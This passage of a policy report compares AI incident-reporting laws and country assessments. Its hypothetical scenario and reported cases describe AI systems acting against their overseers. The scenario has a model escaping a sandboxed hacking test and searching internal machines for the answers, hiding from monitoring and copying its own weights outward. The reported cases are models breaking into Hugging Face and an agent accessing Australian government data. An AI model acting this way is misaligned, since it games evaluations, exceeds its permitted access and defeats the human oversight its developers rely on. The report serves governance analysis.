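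- The developer loses control of a frontier model, causing death or injury.
- A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour.

A catastrophic risk is a risk that, in a single incident, a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also contribute in one of a few listed ways, such as helping to create a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

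SB 53 has all four elements for developers with annual revenue above $500 million, but two details weaken it. When lives are at imminent risk, the developer must work out which authority is appropriate just when it has the least time. And although smaller companies that train frontier models must also report incidents, the law states no fine for those that don't.

New York's legislators first tied reporting to much greater harm, at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026), the final version of the RAISE Act adopts California's definition instead. But New York's deadline is much shorter, so a company that both laws cover will have to report to New York up to twelve days before California's ordinary deadline. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*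 (2025) describes the two laws as nearly identical in wording, except that New York's is stricter in a few places, such as its penalties for repeat violations.

Illinois's SB 315 also covers large frontier developers. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of them, starting in 2028. An audit comes too late to help with an emergency, but an auditor may find an incident that the developer failed to report, so the threat of a penalty is more credible.

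China's rules have the shortest deadlines, but they base reporting on disruption and loss rather than on how a model behaves. A December 2023 draft, which Convergence Analysis summarises, sorted cyber incidents into four severity levels and gave operators one hour to report the top three. An incident would qualify if it interrupted critical information infrastructure for more than 30 minutes, affected water, power or transport for more than 100,000 people, or caused direct losses of more than 5 million yuan (about $700,000). The final rules, which took effect in November 2025, keep the one-hour limit for critical infrastructure and give most other operators four hours. Separate rules on generative AI require providers to report illegal content, which is a different problem from an agent breaking into a database.

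Penalties are much larger in the EU than in California. A developer with worldwide turnover of €50 billion could face an EU fine of up to €1.5 billion, or 3 percent of its turnover, while a $1 million penalty in California would be around 0.002 percent. A fine that small is unlikely to change what a large company does, although the publicity might. Fines may not be the main threat in Europe either. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam told Help Net Security that he expects more corrective orders than major fines in the first year, and that an order to stop using a system could hurt a company more than a fine.

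So most of these laws pass the four-element test, at least for large companies. But a law can pass and still miss most of the incidents that worry people, because any trigger satisfies the test's trigger requirement, even a poor one.

### Incidents that the triggers miss

Gomez and colleagues compared SB 53, the EU AI Act and the Code of Practice with incident rules in fields such as health, finance and nuclear safety. They drew up eight criteria for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response, and applied them to ten documented cases. They judged that five warranted escalation, two an alert and three no action. Ten cases are too few to show how often the criteria would misclassify incidents, and other assessors might have judged some cases differently. The exercise is more useful for finding kinds of incident that existing laws can't handle.

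The EU's list of serious incidents includes breaches of fundamental rights and serious harm to property or the environment, whereas California's SB 53 mostly covers death, injury and catastrophe. In the case of the travel insurer's agent and the patient records, the developer might well have to report under EU law if it knew what had happened. It almost certainly wouldn't have to under SB 53, because nobody died or was hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion. The EU's list is also vaguer. Gomez and colleagues doubt that staff under time pressure could tell whether an incident had infringed "obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights", and suggest that regulators agree on measurable substitutes in advance.

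Neither law combines the damage from smaller incidents. Suppose agents running on the same model carry out 30 separate cyberattacks, each causing $50 million in damage. The total is $1.5 billion, but California's threshold applies to a single incident, so the developer may never have to report any of them. The EU's definition also applies to each event separately.

Two of the ten test cases show why this matters. In the first, thousands of people used Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to make sexualised images of others without their consent, at a peak of about 6,700 images an hour. In the second, OpenAI disclosed that around 500,000 ChatGPT users a week showed possible signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. The second case has no single event from which a reporting deadline could run. It is also hard to know how much of the distress the chatbot caused, since some of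 these people would have been unwell anyway.

A rule for adding up incidents would have to define which incidents are related and over what period to count them. Gomez and colleagues propose looking for a shared cause, such as the same model, dataset or attacker. This is workable within one company but much harder across several, because no developer can see its competitors' incidents and someone would have to collect them all in the same format.

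The duties on near misses are also weak. Signatories to the Code of Practice are expected to include information about near misses in their reports on serious incidents. The shorter deadlines don't apply to this information, so it may arrive in updates every four weeks or in a final report up to 60 days after the developer has resolved the incident. If a near miss isn't connected to a serious incident, the AI Office may learn of it only when the developer updates its safety documents, and the developer judges whether the near miss is important enough for an update. SB 53 has no general duty to report near misses, though its clause on deception covers one kind.

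The International Health Regulations require countries to report even a single case of smallpox, polio caused by a wild virus, SARS or a new type of human influenza, without first judging how serious it is. Gomez and colleagues propose a similar list for AI, which would include a model giving expert-level help with a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon, the theft of a dangerous model's weights, and an AI system evading its developer's control.

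A short form would do for most reports of unsanctioned actions by agents. Schwab and colleagues mention that the UK's AI Security Institute recorded nineteen such actions across ten evaluation runs. Nineteen reports is not many for a national regulator, though an authority with a small staff might struggle to pick out the important ones if every developer reported events like these.

A duty that begins when a developer discovers an incident, as California's 15-day deadline does, also requires more reports from a company that monitors its models carefully than from one that doesn't, because the careful company will discover more incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38 percent of incidents. A reporting law therefore works better alongside a duty to monitor, which none of the four elements covers.

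### What goes into a report

Researchers at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, have worked on what a report should contain. An early CSET report by Hoffmann and Frase, *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (2023), proposed a way to classify harms, separating tangible ones such as injuries from intangible ones. Dixon and Frase (2025), in *AI Incidents*, turned to the reporting form itself. They compared existing AI incident databases with reporting systems in transport, health care and cybersecurity, and arrived at nine components:

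| Component | What the reporter would supply |
|---|---|
| Type of event | Whether harm occurred or nearly occurred |
| Type of harm | Physical, financial, psychological and so on |
| Mechanism of harm | Technical causes, and others such as misuse or weak governance |
| Severity | How many people the incident exposed, for how long, and whether anyone can repair the harm |
| Technical information | Documentation of the system, the model and the data |
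| Context | Purpose, sector, dates, location and existing safeguards |
| Entities and individuals | Who was involved and who was affected |
| Incident response | What anyone did to limit or stop the harm |
| Ethical impact | An assessment using a UNESCO or OECD method |

Dixon and Frase would make reporting compulsory for near misses, such as a self-driving car running a stop sign when no other cars are at the junction, and voluntary for hazards. This distinction is sensible because a developer can usually say when an event happened but may have hundreds of unsafe conditions under review at any time. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) also counts near misses as incidents, and notes that this is consistent with safety research in other fields.

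The full list is too long for a first report. Within 24 hours, an engineer can describe what happened and what the company has switched off, but can't complete an ethical impact assessment. The EU's general cybersecurity law requires an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month. An AI law could use the same stages, requiring the first three or four of Dixon and Frase's components in the early warning and the rest later.

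Even a long form will leave some facts unknown, and the company that files it has reasons to be selective about what it reports. Dixon and Frase therefore also recommend an independent agency to investigate incidents. Without one, the authority that receives a report has to rely largely on the developer's account.

### A model that escapes and harms nobody

Suppose a developer is testing how well an unreleased model can hack. The test environment should be sealed off, but an engineer has misconfigured a server, and the model reaches the company's internal network. It searches several machines for the answers to the test. Staff notice after an hour and shut the model down. Nobody is hurt, no customer loses service and no data leaves the company.

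In California, only the clause on deception could apply, because the other three events require death, injury or other harm. Getting out through a misconfigured server isn't obviously deceptive, so the developer probably has nothing to report. The case would be harder if the model had also deleted logs of its activity. The developer could argue that this falls under the exception for evaluations. The state could reply that the exception covers only evaluations designed to elicit deception, and that this one was designed to measure hacking. They could also disagree about whether an hour on an internal network demonstrates "materially increased" catastrophic risk.

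New York's law should give the same result from January, since it uses the same definition. So should Illinois's, as far as its definition follows California's. California's officials might still learn of the escape from the summaries that large developers must send to the Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from the internal use of their models. But as Gomez and colleagues point out, a developer can choose another "reasonable schedule", and a summary may leave out a single event.

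China's cyber-incident rules would probably not require a report either, because the escape interrupted nothing and cost very little.

Lawyers disagree most about EU law, first over whether the AI Act covers the model at all. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the amended law, shows that the Act applies to providers "placing on the market" general-purpose models in the EU. The Act also excludes models still in research, which suggests that it does not cover an unreleased model in a laboratory test. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that the Act may still cover models that companies use only internally. That argument seems stronger for a model the company already uses for everyday work than for one it has only tested.

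Even if the Act covers the model, the escape probably isn't a serious incident, because the definition requires actual harm. A developer that has signed the Code of Practice would have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, but it would have to consider whether its own model's intrusion into its own network counts as one, and people could reasonably disagree about that too.

Small changes to the facts alter the answer. The table assumes that the AI Act covers the model and that the developer is large and has signed the Code.

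| What the model does | EU, Article 55 | California and New York |
|---|---|---|
| Gets out through a misconfigured server | Probably no report | No report |
| Also hides its activity from the developer's monitoring | Probably no report | Open to dispute |
| Copies its own weights to an outside server | Report within five days | No report, unless it used deception or someone is hurt |
| Breaks into another company's systems | Probably a report within five days | Usually no report, unless it used deception or the harm is catastrophic |
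| Causes a serious injury after the developer loses control | Report within fifteen days | Report |

The fourth row resembles a case OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, in which some of its models escaped a cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says AI models went rogue during testing* reports that OpenAI had described the test environment as "highly isolated". OpenAI also informed the European authorities.

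Commentators disagree about whether OpenAI had to report the incident. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that it was reportable under the Act but warns that future incidents may not be. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) is more doubtful. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) uses the same incident to argue for better information-sharing requirements. According to Financial Express' *Europe’s stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2*, Commission officials told Reuters that OpenAI and Anthropic, which had disclosed similar incidents, had briefed them voluntarily. A voluntary briefing doesn't settle whether a duty existed. The officials also spoke just before the Commission gained its enforcement powers, and it has since begun looking into the incidents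 more formally.

A Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv that OpenAI did not file a formal report on a later incident, known as "RubyGems" (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). The AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company. Euractiv notes that the Act is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before the duty applies. Until the Commission or a court settles that, a developer whose model escapes without hurting anyone can reasonably argue that it has no legal duty to report the escape.

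## A survey of AI provisions in twenty jurisdictions

Unlike California and China, most jurisdictions have no frontier developers to regulate on their own territory, so when a model causes harm there, the company that knows most about the model is probably abroad. Schwab and colleagues examined what twenty such jurisdictions had put into laws, guidance and strategies by 30 July 2026. They believe theirs is the first survey to compare such rules clause by clause.

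### How the survey worked

The sample consists of Australia, Brazil, Canada, Chile, France, Germany, India, Israel, Japan, Kenya, Nigeria, Peru, Singapore, South Africa, South Korea, Switzerland, Taiwan, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the EU. According to outside estimates, no company based in any of them had trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, California's threshold. Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada came closest. The team chose jurisdictions from every region, partly based on which languages its members could read.

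The survey covers four areas, which follow a model from the first assessment of its risks to the aftermath of an accident:

- systemic risk assessment, meaning duties to look for risks that could seriously disrupt a whole sector or lead to a serious incident
- evaluation and verification, meaning tests of what a model does and checks on claims about it
- prohibitions, and monitoring for breaches of them
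- serious incident reporting, using the OECD's definition of a serious incident

An eight-step decision flow determined which documents to include. A document could qualify by defining general-purpose AI or a recognised type of it, such as generative AI, or by having a provision in one of the four areas that addressed risks specific to general-purpose AI. Losing control of an AI system and AI help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons automatically counted as such risks. The document also had to be current and, unless it was a national strategy, had to direct someone to do something. Bills could be included, but were classed as non-binding.

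These rules excluded the Council of Europe's convention on AI, the only binding international treaty on the subject, because it covers AI in general. They would also exclude a data-breach law that never mentions AI, even if it applied to an AI incident.

Five researchers divided the twenty jurisdictions among themselves and searched official sources for the same list of terms, translated where necessary. A search counted as complete only when an outside expert had reviewed the results and named no further documents. The team interviewed experts on Canada, Chile and Japan, and sent written reports to experts on the other seventeen jurisdictions. If a completed search found no provision in one of the four areas, the researchers recorded a confirmed absence. If they could not complete the search, they recorded the coverage as uncertain.

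Schwab and colleagues report 78 confirmed absences for incident reporting across only twenty jurisdictions. They seem to have recorded one for each document that lacked a reporting provision, so the total doesn't measure how many governments lack a rule.

### Many provisions, few of them binding

The team found 101 relevant documents containing 382 provisions. Only 85 of the provisions (22 percent) were in binding law, and more than half of those were in the EU (26) and Brazil (18). Ten jurisdictions had no binding provisions of their own, not counting two provisions in the data-protection rules of a financial free zone in Dubai.

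The number of provisions is a poor measure of their legal force. The United Kingdom had 44, of which twelve were binding. All twelve were in two statutes, one on online safety and one on crime and policing, and none of them put a duty on the provider of a general-purpose model. Eleven jurisdictions had at least one provision in all four areas, but only the EU, the United Kingdom, Australia, Japan and Brazil had more than one in each. Japan was in that group although it had no hard law on the subject.

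Many of the rules also do little to help officials find out that something has gone wrong. Fewer than a quarter of the provisions on risk assessment require anyone to share the results with a named authority. Of 39 absolute bans, 27 specify no way of detecting a breach.

### Who has to report an incident

Schwab and colleagues found that incident reporting was the area most often without provisions. Canada, Chile, France, Germany, Nigeria, Peru, South Africa, Switzerland, Taiwan and the UAE had no reporting duty of their own, although EU law applies in France and Germany. The other ten jurisdictions had 27 reporting provisions between them.

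| Jurisdiction | Reporting provisions | What they include | Binding on any company? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | 5 | Duties on providers, and guidance on how to meet them | Yes |
| India | 5 | Cyber-incident guidelines, rules for online platforms and a planned national database | Yes, but only on platforms |
| Brazil | 4 | A rule for courts, and a bill that would cover providers | No |
| Israel | 3 | Guidance for financial bodies and other deployers | No |
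| Australia | 2 | Guidance, some of it for providers | No |
| Japan | 2 | Guidelines for government bodies and their suppliers | No |
| Singapore | 2 | A recommendation to report incidents above a threshold not yet set | No |
| United Kingdom | 2 | A template that asks developers to have reporting procedures | No |
| Kenya | 1 | A commitment to set up a reporting channel | No |
| South Korea | 1 | Voluntary guidelines for financial companies | No |

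Counting all ten as having a reporting duty is generous. Kenya's channel doesn't exist yet, and the British template asks developers to have procedures without asking them to report anything. Coverage falls quickly under stricter tests:

| What counts as coverage | Own rules only | Including EU law in France and Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Any reporting provision | 10 of 20 (50%) | 12 of 20 (60%) |
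| A binding duty on anyone | 3 of 20 (15%) | 5 of 20 (25%) |
| A binding duty on any company | 2 of 20 (10%) | 4 of 20 (20%) |
| A binding duty on an AI provider | 1 of 20 (5%) | 3 of 20 (15%) |

The last row matters most for frontier AI, because the provider is often the first to learn of an incident. Schwab and colleagues found no binding duty in force on any provider outside the EU. If the insurer's agent had broken into the database of a Canadian or Kenyan health ministry, no rule in the survey would have required the developer to tell the ministry.

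Most of the 27 provisions are also incomplete. Only six set a deadline in hours or days, and the rest use words such as "promptly", leave the deadline to later rules or give no timing. Nineteen state no consequence for failing to report, and two more, both Indian, omit penalties to encourage people to report. The remaining six do state a consequence. Three EU provisions carry fines, two Brazilian ones allow corrective orders, and under one Indian rule a platform can lose its legal protection for what users post.

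Only three provisions have both a deadline and a consequence, and they do little about frontier AI for now. Two are EU articles on high-risk systems, and the EU has largely postponed its rules for those systems. The third gives Brazilian courts 72 hours to report problems with their own use of generative AI.

Under each provision, a single organisation reports on its own model, service or customers. Even if every provision were complete, no authority in the sample would be responsible for combining reports of the same fault in several companies' products.

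### Borrowed channels

Eight of the 27 provisions rely on a reporting channel that a government created for another purpose. India, Israel and South Korea are the main examples.

India's computer emergency response team, CERT-In, already required reports of certain cyber incidents within six hours. Its guidelines now list the AI-assisted exploitation of software flaws as one of these incidents. India's 2026 rules for online intermediaries require platforms to report some material to the authorities, but only if another statute already makes the offence reportable.

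Israel's anti-money-laundering authority tells banks and other regulated bodies to file a report when the use of generative AI or a deepfake makes them suspicious. The reports go through the existing system, but the authority can pick out those that involve AI.

In voluntary guidelines, South Korea's financial regulator asks companies to report immediately when an AI incident that could threaten the wider financial system has happened or may happen. This is one of only two provisions in the survey that deal with anticipated harm. The other, the near-miss clause in the EU's Code of Practice, leaves more to the developer's judgment.

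Borrowing existing rules has practical advantages. The regulator already has powers over the firms, the firms know whom to contact, and nobody has to wait for a parliament to pass an AI law. Guidance from a financial supervisor can also have more force than its legal form suggests. An expert told Schwab and colleagues that the UAE central bank's AI guidance works like hard law because a bank that ignores it risks losing its licence. Some financial rules require firms to look for common causes across incidents, which no AI document in the sample does.

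The EU also relies on existing reporting channels, although the survey classes it as a builder of new ones. Mondaq's *European Commission Issues Draft Guidance Issued On Serious Incident Reporting* explains the Commission's draft guidance of September 2025 on high-risk systems. If another EU law already requires an equivalent report, for example on a cyberattack or a failure at a bank, the AI Act would generally require the provider to report only breaches of fundamental rights. This would spare companies from filing twice, but the AI authorities would depend on other regulators to pass on what they learn.

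The main weakness of a borrowed reporting channel is that its trigger may not cover an AI incident. Suppose a hospital in India uses a chatbot to advise on drug doses, and several patients die after an update makes it recommend dangerous amounts. Nobody has broken into a computer, no personal data has leaked, the chatbot has stayed online and no money has changed hands. Cyber officials, privacy regulators and bank supervisors could reasonably say that the incident falls outside their rules. Unless a health regulator has a rule that covers it, the hospital may not have to tell anyone.

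India and Israel improved borrowed triggers by adding a few words about AI, but the additions deal with attacks and fraud. India's wording might well cover the insurer's agent, which got into the database through a software flaw, but it wouldn't cover the hospital's chatbot.

### Evaluation bodies without enforcement powers

The survey found 136 provisions on evaluation and verification, but only six are in binding law. Ninety of the 136 allow the organisation responsible for a model or system to do the assessment itself.

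Governments have been quicker to build testing capacity than to require tests. Eleven jurisdictions have a body that evaluates AI, such as the British, Canadian and Japanese institutes. Only the EU's AI Office can compel a developer to change a model because of what it finds. The others can publish a worrying result or report it to a ministry.

Of the 144 public bodies in the survey, 48 percent have enforcement powers, but most of these are older regulators with responsibilities such as finance or data protection. Only four of the 31 bodies designed specifically for AI have such powers, and one of the four, a Kenyan office, exists only in a bill.

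This is solid evidence about legal powers, but it is less clear how much harm the separation does. An institute can refer its findings to a regulator, and companies may be more willing to share unreleased models with a body that can't fine them. However, referrals take time, which matters in an emergency. The regulator may have power over a bank that uses the model but none over the company that built it.

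### Rules in preparation

South Korea may soon have a broader reporting duty. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) explains that the country's main AI law can require operators of systems trained with at least 10²⁶ operations to manage risks and report the results to the science ministry. This report covers safety measures, so a company could file it without mentioning a particular incident. A draft notice from September 2025 would also require operators to report serious incidents within seven days, according to Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations*.

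The notice was still a draft almost a year later. BSA, a software industry association, asked the ministry on 24 August 2026 to delay the notice until the government had finished revising the law (BSA, 2026). Enforcement may also be slow. The International Trade Administration, a US government agency, reports that the ministry is generally deferring investigations and fines for at least a year, except in cases of serious social harm such as deaths.

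When the survey closed, Australia had 45 provisions, more than any other jurisdiction outside the EU, but none obliged a company to report an AI incident. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into data held by an Australian government agency. UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents* reports that OpenAI learned of this in August and told the government in mid-September. The government has since accepted all 18 recommendations of an urgent review, including one to consider compulsory reporting within a set time.

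Australia has agreed to consider a reporting duty but has not passed one, though a law now seems likely. 김 (2026), in *프런티어 AI, 규제 틀 안으로…안전관리 의무화 확산*, describes Australia as pursuing legislation on risk assessment and incident reporting. OpenAI and Anthropic have both told the Australian parliament they support a reporting duty, according to the Romanian news report *Inteligența artificială a accesat fără autorizație un sistem guvernamental*.

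### How far the findings hold

Schwab and colleagues found that most rules address what AI produces or how people use it, and few address what a model can do. Their method could have created this pattern, because it admitted documents that define only generative AI, usually by its output. To check this, they removed the twelve documents that had qualified only in this way, which contained 12 percent of the provisions, and repeated the main analysis. The pattern held, though the remaining documents dealt somewhat more with models. This is a useful check on the rules for including documents, but it can't show whether the researchers missed any documents.

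The survey may have missed some documents. As a rough guide, the American government lawyers who survey unemployment insurance laws found a little over four in five of the relevant provisions. If this team identified only 80 percent of the jurisdictions with a reporting provision, the true number would be 12 or 13 (10 ÷ 0.8 = 12.5), and two or three of the ten jurisdictions recorded as having no provision would actually have one. Expert review makes that many errors less likely. A local expert would also be more likely to know about a binding duty on AI providers than about a paragraph in a regulator's guidance, so the finding on providers is more reliable than the exact count of ten.

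The coding also has weak points. A language model helped produce 471 of the 587 records of provisions and absences, and a researcher checked each proposed provision against the original. MIT's *AI Governance Map*, which used language models to classify about 1,000 mostly American documents, warns that the models tended to overstate coverage. Human checks should catch most errors of that kind but are less likely to catch a provision the model overlooked. No one on the team read Korean or Hebrew well, so the Korean and Israeli examples rely on AI-assisted translation.

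The paper is a working draft, and some of its statements conflict. According to the abstract, no jurisdiction outside the EU legally requires developers to evaluate their models, but the findings list such a requirement in South Korea. The discussion attributes incident-reporting duties to bills in Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria, but the findings record them only in Brazil's bill. These conflicts don't affect the main counts for incident reporting.

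The survey's categories come partly from EU law, which favours the EU. A survey built around Japan's system of ministry guidance and government purchasing might have ranked the jurisdictions differently, so the EU's first place is weak evidence that its approach is best. The finding that providers elsewhere have no binding reporting duties is more robust, because the test for incidents came from the OECD and laws could pass it without resembling the EU's. But the survey covered only documents that deal with general-purpose AI, so it could have missed a law that required reports about all AI systems.

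The survey excludes defence and national security because governments publish too little about them. This exclusion makes its findings on the most dangerous capabilities hard to interpret. The survey found only one prohibition concerning chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and none on offensive cyber capabilities, but governments may have dealt with both in military or secret rules. The findings on civilian reporting duties are less affected because those duties are normally public.

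Excluding near-miss duties has a larger effect, because Schwab and colleagues still conclude that no document imposes a binding one. They could have noticed such a duty in a document they were reading for other reasons, but could easily have missed one elsewhere. The conclusion is plausible, but confirming it would take a separate search.

The sample isn't random, so its percentages apply only to these twenty jurisdictions. The share of countries worldwide with an AI reporting rule could well be lower than the half found here, because the sample favours large economies and governments that are active in AI policy. The individual examples are still informative, since one country is enough to show that a government can adapt a borrowed channel or build an evaluation body without giving it power.

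Finally, the 22 percent figure is reliable only as a measure of legal form, because practice can be stricter or laxer than the documents. It probably understates the pressure on companies in Japan and the UAE, where firms tend to follow official guidance. It may overstate the pressure in South Korea, whose eight binding provisions count in full even though the government is deferring most fines.

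## Assessments that grade countries on AI readiness

A survey of legal provisions can't show whether an agency has ever handled an AI incident or practised for one. The World Internet Conference looked for evidence of both in its November 2026 assessment of 24 countries. Its results suggest that governments are much better at monitoring AI risks than at collecting reports of incidents, though the grading rules probably exaggerate the difference. Several other indexes grade countries on AI readiness, but they often measure readiness to use AI.

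### 130 questions about each country

The sample has 13 high-income countries, eight upper-middle-income ones and three poorer ones (Egypt, Ethiopia and India). Unlike the survey by Schwab and colleagues, it includes the United States and China. The assessors used public evidence to answer 130 yes-or-no questions about each country, such as whether it has an official channel for reporting AI incidents. Answers about laws and institutions describe what was in place on 31 August 2026. For actions such as enforcement decisions and exercises, the assessors accepted records from January 2024 onwards.

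The assessors then placed each country in one of five tiers, from S (the highest) through A, B and C to D, on each of 22 indicators. A country's tier depends on which facts the assessors found, so a long list of minor facts can't make up for a missing key one. The World Internet Conference counts tiers S and A as "relatively stable arrangements". It publishes no overall scores or ranking, so readers don't have to accept a formula that lets a good research programme offset a missing emergency plan.

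Of the 24 countries, 16 reached tier S or A for monitoring AI risks, ten (about 40 percent) for emergency response, seven for warning other countries and holding joint exercises, and six for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. The count of ten is calculated by subtracting the 16 results for monitoring and the six for incident reporting from the 32 results in tier S or A that those two indicators and emergency response have in total.

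### What tier A requires

These figures are hard to compare because tier A demands different things on each indicator.

| Indicator | Countries in tier S or A | What tier A requires | Can a country with no incidents reach it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk monitoring | 16 | An agency with the task, a published risk assessment, and either regular reports or a recent warning | Yes |
| Emergency response | 10 | An emergency plan that covers AI, an exercise or a handled incident, and evidence of coordination, review or recovery | Yes, by holding an exercise |
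| Cross-border warnings and exercises | 7 | A multinational exercise with an AI scenario, and either a sharing agreement or a joint warning | Yes |
| Incident reporting and near misses | 6 | An official channel, a legal duty to report, and a published case | No |

A government can meet the monitoring requirements at any time by giving an agency the task and publishing documents. To meet the reporting requirements, it also needs an official record, published since January 2024, of a specific AI incident that an authority received or handled. The next table applies the reporting rules to five invented countries.

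| What the assessors find | Tier |
|---|---|
| A web form for reporting AI incidents and nothing else | B |
| A channel, a legal duty, coverage of near misses and a system for sharing reports, but no published case | B |
| No channel, duty or sharing system, but a published case and an official response to an incident in a public database | B |
| A channel, a legal duty and a published case | A |
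| A channel, a legal duty, a published case, a system for sharing reports and coverage of near misses | S |

The first three countries get the same grade, although only the second requires companies to report anything. Near misses hardly affect the result, even though they are in the indicator's name. A country doesn't have to cover them to reach tier A, and even for tier S it can substitute an official response to an incident in a public database. The six countries with "relatively stable" arrangements may therefore have no rule on near misses.

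Requiring a published case favours countries with more incidents. Suppose two countries have the same channel and the same law, but reportable incidents occur once a year on average in the larger one and once every ten years in the smaller one. The assessment period lasted two years and eight months, or about 2.67 years. If incidents occur at random, the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−2.67), or 93 percent, in the larger country and 1 − e^(−0.267), or 23 percent, in the smaller one. The smaller country would therefore usually get tier B for an equally good system. A government that handled every report in confidence would also remain in tier B.

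The requirement is reasonable because a channel that nobody has used may not work, and a new rule does not prove that anyone carries it out. But tier B groups untested systems with ones that barely exist, so the figure of six is best read as the minimum number of countries that have both a channel and a legal duty.

The rules for emergency response are fairer to countries that have had no incidents, because an exercise counts as much as a real case, but they don't measure how well officials performed in either. A country with an AI emergency plan and a coordination rule reaches tier A even if its officials handled their only incident badly. If a country's emergency plans never mention AI, it gets tier C, however well its officials handled an incident.

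One event can also improve several grades, because the assessors let the same fact count towards different indicators. For example, two countries might both have a reporting channel, a legal duty to report, an AI emergency plan, a coordination rule and an agreement to share information. The first has published one incident and joined one multinational exercise, and the second has done neither. The first gets at least tier A for reporting, emergency response and cross-border work, while the second gets tier B for all three. Those two events account for the whole difference, but a reader might conclude that the second country has three separate weaknesses.

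The results on law and capacity need the same careful interpretation. A bill before parliament and an open investigation of one AI product can be enough for a country to qualify as having "relatively stable" laws, policies and ethical rules. To do well on organisation and implementation capacity, a country needs mandatory rules for its government's own use of AI. Such rules are useful, but they wouldn't help an official who needs a foreign developer to shut down an AI agent.

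### Laws that don't mention AI

The assessors counted rules and reporting channels only if they specifically address AI or mention AI systems, so general cybersecurity and data-protection laws didn't count. This makes coding easier but understates coverage. If a country's cyber law required the travel insurer to report its agent's break-in within a day, the country would get no credit unless the law mentioned AI.

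A small difference in wording can therefore change the result. India's cyber authority added AI-assisted attacks to its list of reportable incidents, so its guidelines could pass the test. A reporting duty in another country that covered the same attacks without naming AI would fail.

The exclusion covers general rules but not regulators' decisions under them. When a data-protection, consumer or competition authority makes a decision about a specific AI product, the assessors count it as regulatory action on AI. A country therefore gets credit for banning a chatbot under a general privacy law, but not for the law itself. This is defensible because the ban shows that the existing law applies to AI, but it also means that the assessment recognises some general laws only after a regulator has used them against an AI product.

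France, Germany and Italy all get credit for EU regulations, so one European reporting duty can appear three times in the count by country. The assessors may also count state and provincial rules if they note where these apply. California's reporting law could count as a duty for the United States, although Congress has passed no equivalent.

### What a "No" means

A "No" means the assessors found no evidence in the sources they had listed. The World Internet Conference acknowledges that a country may have an arrangement that is unpublished or hard to find. Schwab and colleagues recorded an absence only after an outside expert had reviewed the search. The assessors of the 24 countries had no such review, and they answered every question "Yes" or "No", with no option for uncertain cases.

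Errors add up when a tier requires several facts. If the assessors find each fact 90 percent of the time, and their mistakes are independent, they find all three facts needed for tier A in reporting only 73 percent of the time (0.9³). Six countries rated tier A would then suggest that about eight qualify. The 90 percent is hypothetical, and the true rate must vary between countries. It is probably lower for governments that publish little, or in languages the assessors don't read. The choice of countries depended partly on how much public information was available, which reduced this problem but also made the sample less typical of the world.

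The results appear by indicator, so a reader who sees tier B for reporting can't tell whether the country has a strict but untested law or just a web form. The assessors recorded a document, date and web address for every answer. Publishing those records would let others check the grades and try different grading rules.

### Who did the grading

Zeng Yi of Renmin University and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge, led the programme behind the assessment. The writing group came from Chinese institutions and the World Internet Conference itself. Many more people supplied content or comments. Some work at Chinese companies such as Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent, and others at foreign organisations, including the British Standards Institution, Smart Africa and Sri Lanka's cyber response team. No listed contributor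 is from a major American AI developer.

China is one of the countries assessed, and some indicators count what companies publish, such as safety commitments and transparency reports. Chinese developers therefore contributed to an assessment in which their own documents could raise China's grades. That doesn't show that anyone altered a grade, and the incident indicators rely mainly on official records, which are harder for a company to influence. A more likely problem is that a largely Chinese team knows Chinese evidence best. The published method describes checks by researchers, but no review by experts in each country and no rate of agreement between coders, either of which would make the grades easier to trust.

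### How broader indexes treat incidents

Many other organisations grade countries on AI. *The State Of The Art of Existing AI Indexes* (Puerta Pereira, 2025) lists nine indexes. Four broader efforts, some of them newer, deal with incidents in different ways. The *Global Index for AI Safety* (2025) scores countries on safety institutions, laws and research. The Global Index on Responsible AI concentrates on human rights, and Financial Nigeria's *Global index warns AI is advancing faster than govts can protect people* covers its second edition. The Government AI Readiness Index 2025 (Iida, Rahim and colleagues, 2026), from the consultancy Oxford Insights, ranks governments. UNESCO's *Readiness Assessment Methodology* (2023) is a questionnaire that governments use to assess their own countries.

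| Assessment | Countries | Main subject | How it treats incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Global Index for AI Safety* | 40 | Institutions, laws, research and cooperation on AI safety | More recorded incidents lower a country's score |
| Global Index on Responsible AI | 135 | Human rights in the use of AI | Records evidence that governments have misused AI |
| Oxford Insights | 195 | Governments' ability to use AI for public benefit | Includes preparation for new security risks in one of six pillars |
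| UNESCO | Those that choose to take part | Law, society, economy, education and technology | Has no separate part for incidents |

None of the four makes incident reporting or emergency response one of its main headings.

### When an incident lowers the score

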